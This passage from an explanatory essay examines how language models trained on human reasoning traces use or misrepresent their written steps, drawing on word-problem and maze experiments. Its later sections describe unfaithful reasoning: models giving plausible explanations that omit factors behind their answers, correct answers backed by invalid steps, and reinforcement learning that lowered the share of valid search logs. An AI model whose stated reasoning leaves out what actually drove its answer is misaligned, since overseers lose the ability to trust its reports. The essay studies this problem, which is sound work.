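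| Steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Steps from another problem were worse than no steps on familiar problems and didn't help on long ones. Correct steps helped most on hard problems, so their content mattered. But the steps didn't have to be fully readable, since scrambling the first tenth did no harm.

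The conflict between the maze and word-problem results may come partly from the form of the answers. The answer to a maze is a list of moves, so the model can still work step by step while giving it, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number, so all the useful intermediate work has to come first. This wouldn't explain why swapped logs helped so much in the mazes, and neither study tests the idea.

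Other work from 2026 suggests that only part of a trace's content matters. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given reasoning with all the prose removed and the lines in arbitrary order still got 83% of answers right, though they needed the numbers and the stated answer. That experiment tested models only on reading finished reasoning. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) found that training on text that continued after a model had enough support for its answer harmed models. Human traces may contain similar material, such as the snack choosers' looks at an option they had already picked.

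A model trained to imitate can also copy the appearance of a skill. Models trained on the word problems usually compute only the quantities they need. Earlier researchers took this as a sign of planning, but the training solutions also contained only the necessary quantities. When Puduppully's group trained a model on solutions that computed everything, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Similarly, a model trained on think-aloud records will probably sound thoughtful whether or not it has learned to think that way.

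### Written reasoning that omits what mattered

A model's written reasoning can be plausible but omit factors that influenced its answer. Puduppully and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Such reasoning is called unfaithful because it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. People who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings made the same kind of omission.

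Sometimes the written steps don't support the answer at all. On the hardest word problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct steps came with invalid steps, compared with 0.5% on the longest problems of the kind it had trained on. More than half of the invalid solutions had no arithmetic or formatting errors but used the wrong quantity, as if the shopper had divided B's price by A's weight. The model had trained only on valid solutions and had no incentive to hide anything.

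An explanation with invalid steps may still be faithful, because the model may have made and used the mistake it wrote down, and one with valid steps may be unfaithful. But if the steps don't support a correct answer, a reader can't take them as a full account of how the model reached it.

Rewarding correct answers may not improve the accuracy of the steps a model reports. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained one of their maze models further by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid search log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so it did not favor valid logs.

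Training a model to imitate people's reported steps and thoughts could make it more likely to leave things out of its explanations. Suppose the developer trains a model on whole X-rays, the radiologist's ratings and her spoken explanations, which mention only the spot even though she also uses the surrounding tissue. The model could learn to do the same. Its ratings would be accurate and its explanations would sound like hers. To find the omission, the developer could alter the surrounding tissue in an X-ray, leave the spot unchanged, and see whether the rating changes while the explanation stays the same.
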